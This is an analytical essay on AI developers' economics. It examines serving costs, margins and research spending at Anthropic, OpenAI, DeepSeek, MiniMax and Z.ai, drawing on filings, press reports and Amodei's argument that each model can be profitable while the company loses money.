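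This method is good at showing which costs are physically plausible and how they change with the hardware. It also works well for open-weight models, because their designs are public. For a closed model, outsiders have to guess the number of active parameters, and guesses from 100 billion to a trillion give a tenfold range for the cost of reading input. Outsiders also can't calculate from the physics what the developer pays for a chip-hour or how many of its chips are idle at night. An estimate that assumes full use and well-tuned software is closer to a minimum than to the actual cost.

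*Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) describes a model that the research firm SemiAnalysis uses to build up estimates of developers' finances by product, subscription tier and type of customer. The article appeared in July, before Anthropic's accounts were public, so its headline forecast can be checked against them. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, Anthropic's $567 million operating loss for the third quarter included a $2 billion noncash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without the charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The forecast was therefore wrong about the operating result but perhaps right about a measure that leaves out unusual charges. This is a weak test of the model's estimates of serving costs, because an error in them could cancel out an error in the estimates of revenue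 or research spending.

### Prices charged by hosts of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, rent chips and sell access to it. Companies that do this, called hosts, did not pay to develop the model and have to compete with others selling the same model. Unless a host is selling at a loss, its price is an upper limit on what the model costs to serve, and perhaps on what closed models of similar size and design cost to serve.

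In spring 2026, hosts typically charged about $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens for V4-Pro. With no discount for cached input, a customer using ten million input tokens and one million output tokens would pay $20.88 for V4-Pro and $75 for Opus 4.7. If Opus cost no more to serve than the hosts charged for V4-Pro, Anthropic would have kept at least 72% of the price.

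The weak point is the assumption that the two models cost about the same to serve. At these prices, Anthropic would break even if serving Opus cost 3.6 times V4-Pro's price, and would lose money if it cost more. Anthropic does not publish the size of its models, and Opus could well have many times V4-Pro's 50 billion active parameters. Better performance doesn't reliably indicate a larger model, since it can also come from better training.

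On the other hand, the hosts' prices may be far above their costs. By the simple arithmetic above, reading a million tokens with 50 billion active parameters costs about $0.06, roughly a thirtieth of the $1.74 price. Idle chips, long prompts and imperfect software explain some of the gap, and the host's profit may explain some of the rest. A large developer can probably also fill its batches better than a small host. If V4-Pro's cost is a small fraction of its price, Opus could be much bigger and still profitable.

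A host may also sell below cost to win customers or to earn some revenue from spare capacity. DeepSeek itself offered V4-Pro output at $0.87 until the end of May 2026, a quarter of the later price. Anyone who treated that promotional price as an upper limit on cost could have badly underestimated the cost. The prices of several unconnected hosts over several months are a safer guide, because the hosts are unlikely to all keep losing money on the same model.

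This evidence makes it plausible that frontier developers earn a healthy margin on metered sales, but it is much stronger for smaller closed models than for the largest ones.

### DeepSeek's disclosure of 2025

On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published rare operating figures for its own service, covering two models, V3 and the reasoning model R1, over the 24 hours to noon Beijing time on 28 February. DeepSeek used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. Assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, it put the day's cost at $87,072. It then calculated what it would have earned by charging R1's standard price for every token.

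| Tokens | Billions in the day | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input fetched from cache | 342 | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Input read afresh | 266 | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total, from unrounded token counts, was $562,027. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of $474,955, or 545% of the cost. A profit margin is a share of revenue and can't exceed 100%, and DeepSeek's theoretical margin was 84.5%. Many readers mistook the 545% for the margin.

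DeepSeek said that its actual revenue was substantially lower than the theoretical $562,027 because V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got discounts at off-peak hours. Charging every token at V3's standard price would have halved the theoretical revenue to about $281,000, before accounting for free use or discounts. DeepSeek needed to collect only 15.5% of the $562,027 to cover the assumed rent, but it did not publish its actual revenue, so outsiders cannot tell whether it made money on serving.

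The cost figure also omits salaries and research. When demand fell at night, DeepSeek moved servers from answering users to research and training, so the serving cost excluded many hours when the chips would otherwise have been mostly idle. A company without research to run during those hours would have had to pay for them as part of serving.

The physical figures are the more valuable part of the disclosure because they are direct evidence of how fast the chips process tokens and how heavily they are used, the two parts of the formula that outsiders usually have to guess. About 1,800 chips, older and weaker than those now in use, could handle 776 billion tokens in a day of real traffic. But V3 and R1 had only 37 billion active parameters each, so the figures do not show what a much larger model costs to serve.

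### The 85% margin from Anthropic's filing

*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, by Palazzolo in The Information, takes its 85% figure from the filing of 26 October 2026. Anthropic kept only 45% of its revenue after paying for all its compute in the first half of 2026, so the 85% figure can't be what remains after those costs, and it isn't the company's gross margin either.

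At an 85% margin, costs are 15% of revenue, which for the first half of 2026 is about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill. Anthropic's income statement has a single line for compute, but the filing seems to contain more detail on the split. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the first-half bill went to research and that an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. If so, at least 82% of revenue remained after paying for serving compute, so 85% fits well as a margin over that compute alone.

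The period the figure covers is less clear. The October filing covered nothing after June, and Anthropic added the third quarter in an amendment a week later. The figure could describe the whole first half or only the second quarter, for which Tully gives revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion. In that quarter, 15% of revenue would have been 31% of compute, again just under a third. The figure fits 2025 poorly, because Anthropic had projected a gross margin of about 40% for that year.

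On this reading, the 85% leaves out research compute, all staff costs, and the share of sales that cloud partners keep, which Anthropic books as marketing. If the partners kept a fifth of their sales, as in the earlier illustration, deducting that share would reduce the 85% to about 75%. It is unclear whether the serving estimate includes free users, or whether Anthropic charged idle chips to research.

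This inference from totals shows what the 85% probably measures, but it does not replace a definition from Anthropic. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic's customers as a group paid much more in early 2026 than the compute for their requests cost. It should not be treated as a company-wide gross margin.

It also doesn't cover the third quarter, which was more expensive. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that total compute spending, including research, rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. About half of the third quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill was for the expensive short-term capacity, and the effect on the serving margin depends on how much of that capacity was used for customers' requests.

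### Why a plan can lose money when the metered price doesn't

A company can make a large profit on metered use of a model while losing money on flat-fee subscriptions to it. The developer on Anthropic's $200 plan had monthly use that would have cost $6,000 at metered prices. Anthropic lost less than the $5,800 difference, because its metered prices include profit. At a serving margin of 85%, the use cost $900 to serve and Anthropic lost $700. At a margin of 60%, it cost $2,400 and Anthropic lost $2,200.

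By the same calculation, a $200 plan covers its serving cost until the subscriber's use reaches about $1,333 at metered prices if the margin is 85%, or $500 if it is 60%.

Whether the plan makes money depends on average use. Suppose five subscribers in a hundred each use $6,000 worth a month and the other 95 each use $400 worth. At an 85% margin, the heavy users cost $4,500 to serve and the rest cost $5,700, against fees of $20,000. The plan makes money overall even though it loses money on the heavy users. If cheap and capable agents turned 15 of the light users into heavy ones, the total cost would rise to $22,800 and the plan would lose money. A developer can respond by limiting use.

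A company can accurately report a high margin on metered sales and a much lower one for its whole service, because the second figure includes free users. Margins also depend on the mix of customers. Axios, citing the expense-tracking company Ramp, reports that 28% of corporate spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went through personal consumer plans, which are less profitable than business plans.

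### Objections to the claim that serving is profitable

Sceptics argue that serving looks profitable only because someone else pays for part of the compute. Axios notes that developers get discounts through partnerships and Microsoft reportedly provides compute to OpenAI below market rates. A cloud company that also owns shares in a developer may accept a low price because it hopes to gain on the shares. In that case, the developer's accounts understate what it would cost a company without such a partner to provide the same service.

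Subsidised compute matters less when the margin is high. If the price of compute doubled, a serving margin of 85% would fall to 70%, while one of 40% would become a loss of 20% of revenue. Compute would have to cost more than six times as much to eliminate the 85% margin. Independent hosts also weaken the objection, because many of them have no such partner and still sell large models at a fraction of the frontier developers' prices. Subsidised compute is therefore a serious objection to the modest margins that press reports gave for 2025, but a much weaker one to an 85% margin.

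Axios also cites the data firm PitchBook as saying that developers' margins are still negative, then puts Anthropic's margin at about 40% for 2025. The two claims can't refer to the same measure of margin. Axios adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money despite discounts. That is true of the companies as a whole, whose costs include research, but it doesn't show that they lost money on each complex query.

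Another objection is that answers don't get cheaper when tokens do. Models that reason at length before replying, and agents that work for hours, use many more tokens per task than a simple chatbot. If the cost of a token falls by two-thirds and a task needs ten times as many, the task costs over three times as much. When developers charge by the token, customers bear most of this increase, because the bill grows with the number of tokens and the developer earns its margin on each one. The developer's risk is that customers decide the task isn't worth the price. So far they have kept buying, and Axios reports, again from Ramp's data, that total corporate spending on AI rose as prices fell.

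The objection is stronger for subscriptions, where extra tokens bring in no extra money. It also has some force for metered sales when sessions become very long. In the batching example, quadrupling conversation length quadrupled the cost of each output token, so a flat price per token could become unprofitable. Developers can charge more for very long prompts, as Google and Anthropic have both done at times, or find ways to shrink the cache.

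A broader worry is that serving will become more expensive as developers grow. In SiliconANGLE's *The hidden threat in Anthropic’s prospectus* (2026), guest columnist Jason Bloomberg notes that ordinary software costs almost nothing to copy and that cloud computing became cheaper per unit as providers expanded, but he thinks it is probably wrong to expect the same of AI.

The engineering only partly supports this view. Larger services can more easily fill their batches and keep their chips busy, which lowers the cost per token, but there is little further gain once the batches are full. After that, the price of chips matters more, and a developer that grows faster than it planned may have to pay extra for them. Something like this happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when its compute costs rose 77% while its revenue rose 47%, by Strauss and O'Reilly's figures. This may not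 last. Dina reports that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, and that TechCrunch thought the fall in margins was more likely to be temporary than lasting.

One quarter's figures can't settle the matter, particularly since the compute total mixes research with serving. Knowing how many tokens Anthropic served would help a great deal, because dividing the serving bill by that number would show whether the average cost per token was rising. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that American regulators already require oil and gas producers to report their output, average sale price and average production cost. They want AI developers to report the same figures for tokens, using a common definition, because companies divide text into tokens differently and a million tokens from one developer may contain more text than a million from another.

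## What company accounts show when research spending is removed

Company accounts allow a direct test of the claim that a developer would be profitable if it did not pay for training. The table adds research spending back to each company's operating result, in billions of dollars.

| Company and period | Standing of the figures | Revenue | Gross margin | Research | Operating result | Result before research |
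|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Audited, leaked | 3.70 | 28% | 7.81 | −8.78 | −0.97 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Audited, leaked | 13.07 | 43% | 19.18 | −20.92 | −1.74 |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Listing document | 0.053 | 28% | 0.142 (compute only) | −0.261 | −0.119 |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | Listing document | 0.027 | 67% | 0.183 (compute only) | −0.285 | −0.102 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Operating loss from a leaked draft filing, research from press reports | 4.59 | 40% (projected) | 4.1 (compute only) | about −8 | about −3.9 |
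| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Filed, unaudited, research estimated | 16.29 | Not reported | about 6.0 (compute only) | −0.69 | about +5.3 |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Filed, unaudited | 16.96 | Not reported | Not reported | −0.57 | Probably positive |

Only OpenAI's rows include the full research expense. For the other companies, the table adds back research compute but not research staff pay, so it understates their results before research spending. The gross margins for MiniMax and Z.ai include only serving compute as a cost.

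### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI has not published its accounts. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained audited statements and reported figures from them in June 2026, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. capefearadvisors treat the figures as "reported, not filed", which seems right because outsiders can't read the notes that would explain what each line contains. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, repeats the Financial Times' rounded totals, which agree with the more detailed figures in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). The administration line below is what remains after subtracting the other costs.

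| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.65 | −7.50 |
| Gross profit | 1.05 | 5.57 |
| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 |
| Administration and other | −0.91 | −1.58 |
| Operating result | −8.78 | −20.92 |
| Result before research | −0.97 | −1.74 |

OpenAI would have lost $1.74 billion in 2025 even if all its research had been free. That loss equals 13 cents per dollar of revenue, down from 26 cents in 2024. Altman had said in August 2025 that the company would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training.

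OpenAI beat its 2025 revenue target of $10 billion by about $3 billion, according to Stan, so weak sales were not the reason. Its gross profit rose by $4.5 billion, but a $4.6 billion rise in marketing expense offset the whole gain.

Altman mentioned only training. The closest figure in the accounts is the $10.59 billion of research expense that OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its main supplier of computing capacity. Removing only that expense leaves a loss of $10.33 billion. The Microsoft figure is a rough estimate of training costs, since the payments may also cover experiments and OpenAI may have trained models on other suppliers' chips. A better estimate would still leave a loss, because OpenAI needed to remove $20.92 billion of costs to break even and its entire research expense was $19.18 billion.

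Spreading research over several years does not help either. Under Damodaran's procedure, OpenAI's adjusted result for 2025 is:

Adjusted operating result = −20.92 + 19.18 − A = −1.74 − A

Here A is the year's charge for research from earlier years. It can't be negative, so no schedule can produce a result better than −$1.74 billion. If research lasts one year, A is the whole 2024 expense of $7.81 billion and the loss is $9.55 billion. If it lasts two years, half of the 2024 expense brings the loss to $5.65 billion before any charge for 2023 research. For a life of *n* years, the loss is at least 1.74 + 7.81/*n* billion dollars. The same reasoning rules out a profit in 2024, when the best possible result was −$0.97 billion.

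OpenAI may have done better before research costs in the later months of 2025 than its full-year figures show, which would help Altman's case. Revenue was approaching $2 billion a month by the end of the year, TechSpot reports, against an average of about $1.1 billion for the year. But Sevilla and colleagues studied August to December and put the margin before research close to zero, which supports "about to break even" more than "very profitable".

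Some of OpenAI's revenue also came from its own investors. The Japanese investment company SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025, according to *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍* (赵, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times' report. If all of that was revenue, one shareholder accounted for nearly 7% of sales. Without SoftBank's payments, the loss before research could have been as high as $2.6 billion.

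### What OpenAI's 43% gross margin includes

Press reports put OpenAI's 2025 gross margin at 33%, while its audited figures give 43%. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which 赵 splits by expense line, help explain the gap.

| OpenAI's costs in 2025, billions of dollars | Total | Paid to Microsoft | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | 7.50 | about 6 | about 81% |
| Research and development | 19.18 | 10.59 | 55% |
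| Sales and marketing | 5.73 | 0.53 | 9% |
| Administration and other | 1.58 | 0.04 | 3% |
| Total | 33.99 | about 17.2 | about 51% |

OpenAI owed Microsoft a share of its revenue, about $2.6 billion if the unconfirmed rate of 20% is right. That payment should appear in the third column. It is far too large for the marketing or administration lines, and there is no obvious reason to call it research, so OpenAI probably books it in cost of revenue.

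Subtracting $2.6 billion from the $7.5 billion cost of revenue leaves $4.9 billion. Sevilla and colleagues used press reports that put compute for paying users at about $4.5 billion, and card fees and customer support could easily account for the other $0.4 billion. That would leave almost nothing for the compute that served free users. A 33% margin implies about $8.8 billion in total inference spending, so free users cost roughly $4.3 billion, and OpenAI must have booked most of that on another line.

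| Costs counted | Cost, billions of dollars | Margin on $13.07 billion of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for paying users | 4.5 | 66% |
| The same, plus Microsoft's revenue share | 7.1 | 46% |
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts | 7.5 | 43% |
| Compute for all users, without the revenue share | 8.8 | 33% |
| Compute for all users, plus the revenue share | 11.4 | 13% |

On this reading, the 43% margin leaves out most of the cost of free use, and the 33% margin leaves out Microsoft's share. Neither figure is wrong, but each omits a large cost that is included in the other. With both costs included, the margin is only 13%. This reconstruction depends on press figures for inference and on the 20% rate, so the amounts could be off by several hundred million dollars.

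### Free users and pay in shares

The marketing line is the most likely place for free users' compute, because it grew fivefold in a year and is large enough to include it. However, only $0.53 billion of the marketing expense went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier. Other suppliers may have provided most of the compute for free users, or the press estimate of total inference may be too high.

OpenAI may also have booked part of the cost of free use as research. That would matter more, because adding back research would then remove part of the cost of running ChatGPT. In the worst case, research spending includes about $3.7 billion of free use, and the loss before actual research is about $5.5 billion. If free use is all booked as marketing, the loss stays at $1.74 billion.

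OpenAI would have made a profit of about $2.5 billion, a healthy 19% of revenue, if it had paid for neither research nor free users. This assumes that the cost of serving free users is all recorded under marketing. It also assumes that OpenAI would have won every paying customer without a free version, which is hard to believe.

Adding back research spending already removes the share-based pay given to researchers, so adding back share-based pay as well removes only what other staff received. That amount would have to exceed $1.74 billion, about 12% of all non-research costs, for OpenAI to show a profit before research and share-based pay.

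Leaving out share-based pay could close the gap. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that operations staff cost $1.2 billion between August and December, which equals $2.9 billion a year, and they think most of it was shares. If shares made up 60% of it, they would just cover the gap. But the annual figure is too high if OpenAI had fewer employees earlier in the year. From these numbers, my best guess is a result near zero, but leaving out share-based pay is hard to justify here anyway, because staff who stopped receiving shares would want more cash.

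### MiniMax and Z.ai

Both Chinese developers earned a positive margin on serving, so the first version of the claim was true of them. Epoch AI's breakdown of their costs shows that the second version was false.

| Millions of dollars | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Serving compute | −38 | −9 |
| Research compute | −142 | −183 |
| Staff | −48 | −72 |
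| Other costs | −86 | −48 |
| Operating result | −261 | −285 |
| Without research compute | −119 | −102 |
| Without research compute or any staff | −71 | −30 |

The last row excludes far too much cost, since it leaves out the people who run the service as well as the researchers. Both companies still lose money, because their other costs are several times what they earned from serving. These totals include share-based pay and leave out changes in the value of financial instruments, so they are roughly comparable with an operating result.

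The losses result more from small size than from the cost of AI models. A company with $27 million of revenue has few sales over which to spread its marketing and administrative costs. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was nearly 500 times that, but it still had a loss before research spending because its marketing expense grew.

### Anthropic before and after the start of 2026

Anthropic's income statement has no separate lines for cost of revenue or research. Nolan gives total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Subtracting that total from revenue gives the operating loss, so the total includes the costs of serving customers along with all other operating costs.

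Research spending therefore can't simply be subtracted, but readers can still calculate what share of the compute bill would have to be research for Anthropic to break even without it. If the true share is higher, the company made a profit before research.

| Billions of dollars | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | All other operating costs | Operating result | Research share of compute needed to break even |
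|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.59 | about 7.3 | about 5.3 | about −8 | Over 100% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | 3.01 | −1.67 | 49% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | 5.03 | +0.97 | None |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | 7.66 | −0.57 | 6% |

Strauss and O'Reilly note that the annual accounts in the filing are audited but the 2026 quarterly accounts are not. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also warns that the information is incomplete and may change. The 2025 operating loss figure comes from a leaked draft of the filing. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the loss at $8 billion, and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts it at more than $8 billion.

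Anthropic's compute figure for 2025 is inferred, but two methods give similar results. Deutscher writes that computing costs were more than 91% of the operating loss, which gives about $7.3 billion. Sacra reports $4.38 billion for the first nine months, and Tully's ratio of revenue to compute for the fourth quarter implies another $3 billion or so. The 91% is easy to misread because it compares a cost with a loss; compute was about 58% of total operating costs that year.

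In 2025 Anthropic was in a worse position than OpenAI. Its non-compute costs exceeded its revenue, so it would have lost about $0.7 billion even if all its compute, for both serving and research, had been free. Excluding the $4.1 billion that press reports say it spent on training leaves a loss of about $3.9 billion. That loss still includes research staff pay and other research costs, but removing them seems unlikely to bring Anthropic to break-even. They would have to make up nearly three-quarters of the $5.3 billion of non-compute costs, which also cover marketing, administration and the cloud partners' share of sales.

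Earlier estimates showed a smaller loss for 2025. Epoch AI used a projected loss of $5.2 billion, reported in December 2025, and the same training bill, which gives a loss before research compute of $1.1 billion. Epoch's total for compute was $6.8 billion, fairly close to the later $7.3 billion, so most of the difference lies in other costs. Share-based pay probably explains much of the gap, because the projection was for a loss before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and companies often exclude share-based pay from that measure when they present it to investors.

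In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was two and a half times its revenue for all of 2025, and it made an operating profit even with all research spending included. It returned to a loss in the third quarter, but would have been profitable without research spending if research made up at least 6% of its compute.

If research took two-thirds of the compute bill in the first half of 2026, in line with Downing's report, profit before research compute was about $5.3 billion, or 32% of revenue. If it took only half, that profit was about $3.8 billion. Both figures are net of the cloud partners' share of sales and all staff pay, including researchers', so they are much stronger evidence for the second version of the claim than an 85% margin on serving compute.

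Unlike OpenAI's profit, this one remains after a charge for earlier research. Suppose research took two-thirds of compute in every quarter and stays useful for two quarters, the short life that Lorica's figures on Anthropic's sales suggested. The charge for each quarter is then the average cost of research compute in the previous two quarters.

| Billions of dollars | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | First half |
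|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute in the previous two quarters | 2.50 | 3.17 | 5.67 |
| Charge for earlier research, at two-thirds | 1.67 | 2.12 | 3.78 |
| Result before research compute | 0.59 | 4.68 | 5.27 |
| Adjusted operating result | −1.08 | +2.56 | +1.49 |

The adjusted result for the half-year is positive if research took more than about 21% of compute throughout. However, all of the profit comes from the second quarter, so it depends on three months of unusually fast growth.

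Some of the revenue may also be less secure. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If their share was the same in the first half, losing all of them would have cut revenue for that period by $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion, though serving costs would also have fallen. Anthropic would still have made a sizeable profit before research spending.

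### Why the net losses are so much larger

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, while its operating loss was $1.26 billion. Most of the difference, $94.3 billion, came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar contracts, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. These changes are unrelated to running or developing models.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion under a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, and the value of those shares then triples. The company now owes the investor shares worth $3 billion. If it carries the note at its current value, it records a loss of $2 billion. A fall in the share value would produce a gain.

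The charge was large because Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, by Sacra's figures. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, puts the charge at $72.4 billion for the first half alone. Existing shareholders do bear a cost, because they will own a smaller part of a more valuable company once the notes convert. But the charge doesn't show that Claude loses money, and cutting research would not have reduced it. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash over the same nine months.

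The remaining items are smaller. Interest income of $2.4 billion exceeded the operating loss, which leaves roughly $11 billion of other charges outside operations.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts contain the same kind of charge, and it has led to several different figures for the company's loss. 赵 reports $41.5 billion in losses from changes in the value of convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price). These brought the full net loss to $60.4 billion. OpenAI attributed about $21.9 billion of that to other owners, leaving the $38.5 billion loss reported in most headlines.

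A fourth figure, a loss of about $8 billion, is easier to misuse because it leaves out more than the one-time accounting adjustment TechSpot mentions. 赵 explains that it also excludes share-based pay, compute paid for with Microsoft credits and other non-cash costs. The operating loss was $20.92 billion, so these exclusions removed nearly $13 billion of operating costs, some of which were for research. Adding the full $19.18 billion research expense back to the $8 billion loss would remove those research costs twice and give a false profit of about $11 billion.

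## Profit per model: the argument and a test on GPT-5

On Cheeky Pint, Amodei used an example to argue that a company can lose money even when each of its models is profitable. In the example, a model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and brings in $200 million in 2024. Each later model costs ten times as much as the one before and brings in twice its cost.

| Millions of dollars | Revenue from last year's model | Spending on next year's model | Company's result |
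|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 2024 | 200 | −1,000 | −800 |
| 2025 | 2,000 | −10,000 | −8,000 |
| 2026, if spending levels off | 20,000 | −10,000 | +10,000 |

The first three rows are Amodei's, and the fourth continues his example with no further rise in spending. The developer then recovers all $8.9 billion of its earlier losses in a single year. If it had increased its spending tenfold again, it would have lost $80 billion that year.

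### The general formula

Let C be the amount a developer spent last year on the model it now sells. The developer earns r times C from that model after the cost of serving it, and spends g times C on the next one.

Company's result for the year = rC − gC = C × (r − g)

The model makes a profit if r is greater than 1, but the company makes a profit only if r is greater than g. The table shows the company's profit or loss for every $100 it spent on development last year.

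| Return on each model (r) | Spending grows tenfold (g = 10) | Threefold (g = 3) | By half (g = 1.5) | Not at all (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −950 | −250 | −100 | −50 |
| 1 | −900 | −200 | −50 | 0 |
| 2 | −800 | −100 | +50 | +100 |
| 3 | −700 | 0 | +150 | +200 |

In the left-hand column, all four companies lose similar amounts. When growth stops, two become profitable, one breaks even and one keeps losing money. A large loss during rapid growth therefore gives little information about r, which determines whether the business eventually makes a profit.

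Tenfold growth is an extreme case. Amodei told Patel that computing capacity was growing about threefold a year, and OpenAI's audited research expense grew about 2.5-fold in 2025. Amodei expects growth to slow. He thinks the economy might grow by 10% to 20% a year even with powerful AI, so spending on compute can't triple every year for long.

### What happens when spending levels off

Amodei gave Patel a second example for that stage. A developer spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to train models and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. Each model costs $50 billion to develop and earns $100 billion after serving costs, so r is 2, g is 1 and the company makes $50 billion a year.

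The same example can be written in terms of margins. If a developer pays K for compute and uses a share s of it for research, it has (1 − s)K left for serving. At a gross margin of m, serving costs equal (1 − m) times revenue.

Profit before other costs = (1 − s)K / (1 − m) − K

This is positive when m is greater than s, that is, when revenue exceeds total spending on compute. OpenAI's revenue fell short in 2025, at $13.1 billion against about $17 billion spent on serving and research compute. Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute spending in the first half of 2026, at $16.3 billion against $8.9 billion. Any remainder must still cover salaries, marketing and the cloud partners' share of sales.

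Amodei added that a developer orders compute in advance, so it makes a profit when it underestimates demand. When it overestimates demand, he said, the unsold capacity goes to research and the developer makes a loss.

Patel doubted that r would stay high once progress slowed. A developer can charge well above cost only while its model is better than the alternatives, so if every developer stopped improving its model, rivals would catch up and r would fall along with g. Amodei answered that the cost of entry would keep the field to three or four companies, as in cloud computing, and that models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He referred to the Cournot model, a standard economic model in which a few firms each choose how much to produce and prices end up above their costs.

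The cloud comparison makes his answer plausible, but the Cournot result requires few sellers. Many companies host open-weight models, and their number doesn't depend on how many developers can afford a frontier training run.

### Revenue before and after serving

The $200 million in Amodei's first example is revenue. He set aside the cost of serving, saying the model would still be "kind of in a good state". If serving costs half of the revenue, the remaining $100 million only covers the cost of training. At the 33% gross margin that press reports gave for OpenAI in 2025, $66 million remains and the model loses $34 million.

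To break even, a model needs a gross margin of 50% if it brings in two dollars of revenue for each dollar spent on developing it, 33% if it brings in three, and 25% if it brings in four.

When Amodei returned to the argument in a conversation with Patel in February 2026, he included the cost of serving. In this version, a model costs $1 billion to train, brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, which leaves a profit of $2 billion. Training the next model costs $10 billion, so the company loses $7 billion that year. This example is much more robust, because serving costs could triple before the model stopped making money. But most of the improvement comes from assuming twice as much revenue per dollar of training, and he offered no evidence for either ratio.

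Both versions also leave out marketing, offices and the cut that cloud partners take. A developer has to pay for these whichever model it sells, so a strict calculation of r would deduct them too.

### Which research costs belong to a model

A developer can make a model look more profitable by counting only part of its development cost. Counting only the final training run gives the lowest cost. A fuller count adds preparatory experiments, failed runs, data and researchers' pay.

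The compute used in a model's final training run can be a poor guide to the total used to develop it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, an earlier OpenAI model, because OpenAI had shifted its effort to refining the model after the main run. Developing GPT-5 probably still took more compute in total. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

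Amodei's slogan, "Each model makes money, but the company loses money", can be true simply because experiments are left out of each model's cost. Suppose a company spends 6 every year on research, with 2 going to the final training run and 4 to experiments and salaries, and each year's model earns 5 after serving costs. If the company counts only the final run as the model's cost, every model makes a profit of 3. Yet the company loses 1 every year, and it will go on losing 1 because its spending is already level.

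To avoid the problem, the research costs charged to all the models must add up to the company's total research spending. Amodei's own comparison with drug development supports this, since a drug company has to recover the cost of its failed drugs from the ones that reach the market.

Dividing the total between models still requires some arbitrary choices. OpenAI's earlier reasoning models, o1 and o3, probably contributed to GPT-5, and work on GPT-5 will probably contribute to GPT-6. It can also be unclear how many models to count. Sacra notes that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one underlying model with different safeguards and different rules on who may use it.

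One simple method assigns each model the cost of all research since the previous major release. This leaves out earlier research that the model used and includes research that later models will use. The two errors would cancel if spending were level. When spending is growing, the second error is larger, so the method somewhat overstates the model's research cost.

### Shrinking returns and short sales lives

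Dubach points out in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* that Amodei's argument needs customers to pay enough more for each new model to maintain a twofold return while development costs rise tenfold. To explain why they would, Amodei said that spending ten times as much might take a model from the level of a smart undergraduate to that of a smart PhD student, and that a pharmaceutical company would often value the better model about ten times as highly.

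Anthropic's early sales fit this pattern. By his account, sales were about $100 million in 2023 and about $1 billion in 2024, and were running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026.

If sales grow more slowly than costs, the return shrinks with each model. The next table starts from Amodei's 2026 example, but earnings after serving costs grow fivefold from one model to the next while development costs grow tenfold.

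| Billions of dollars | Development cost | Earnings after serving | Return (r) | Lifetime profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 3 | 3.0 | +2 |
| Second model | 10 | 15 | 1.5 | +5 |
| Third model | 100 | 75 | 0.75 | −25 |

The third model loses more than three times what the first two earned. Anthropic came close to these growth rates in the third quarter of 2026. A full year at that quarter's pace would multiply revenue by 4.6 and compute costs by almost ten, though some of the rise in costs came from expensive short-term capacity.

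Amodei said that if models stopped improving, a developer might find that it had "spent a lot of money" for nothing, and its business would then return to its earlier size. He did not discuss how that loss would compare with the earlier profits.

If each model costs g times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together cost about C/(g − 1), where C is now the cost of the latest one. Their combined profit is (r − 1) times that amount, which covers the loss from a complete failure of the latest model only if r is at least g. In Amodei's first example, where r is 2 and g is 10, the earlier profits would cover about a ninth of the loss.

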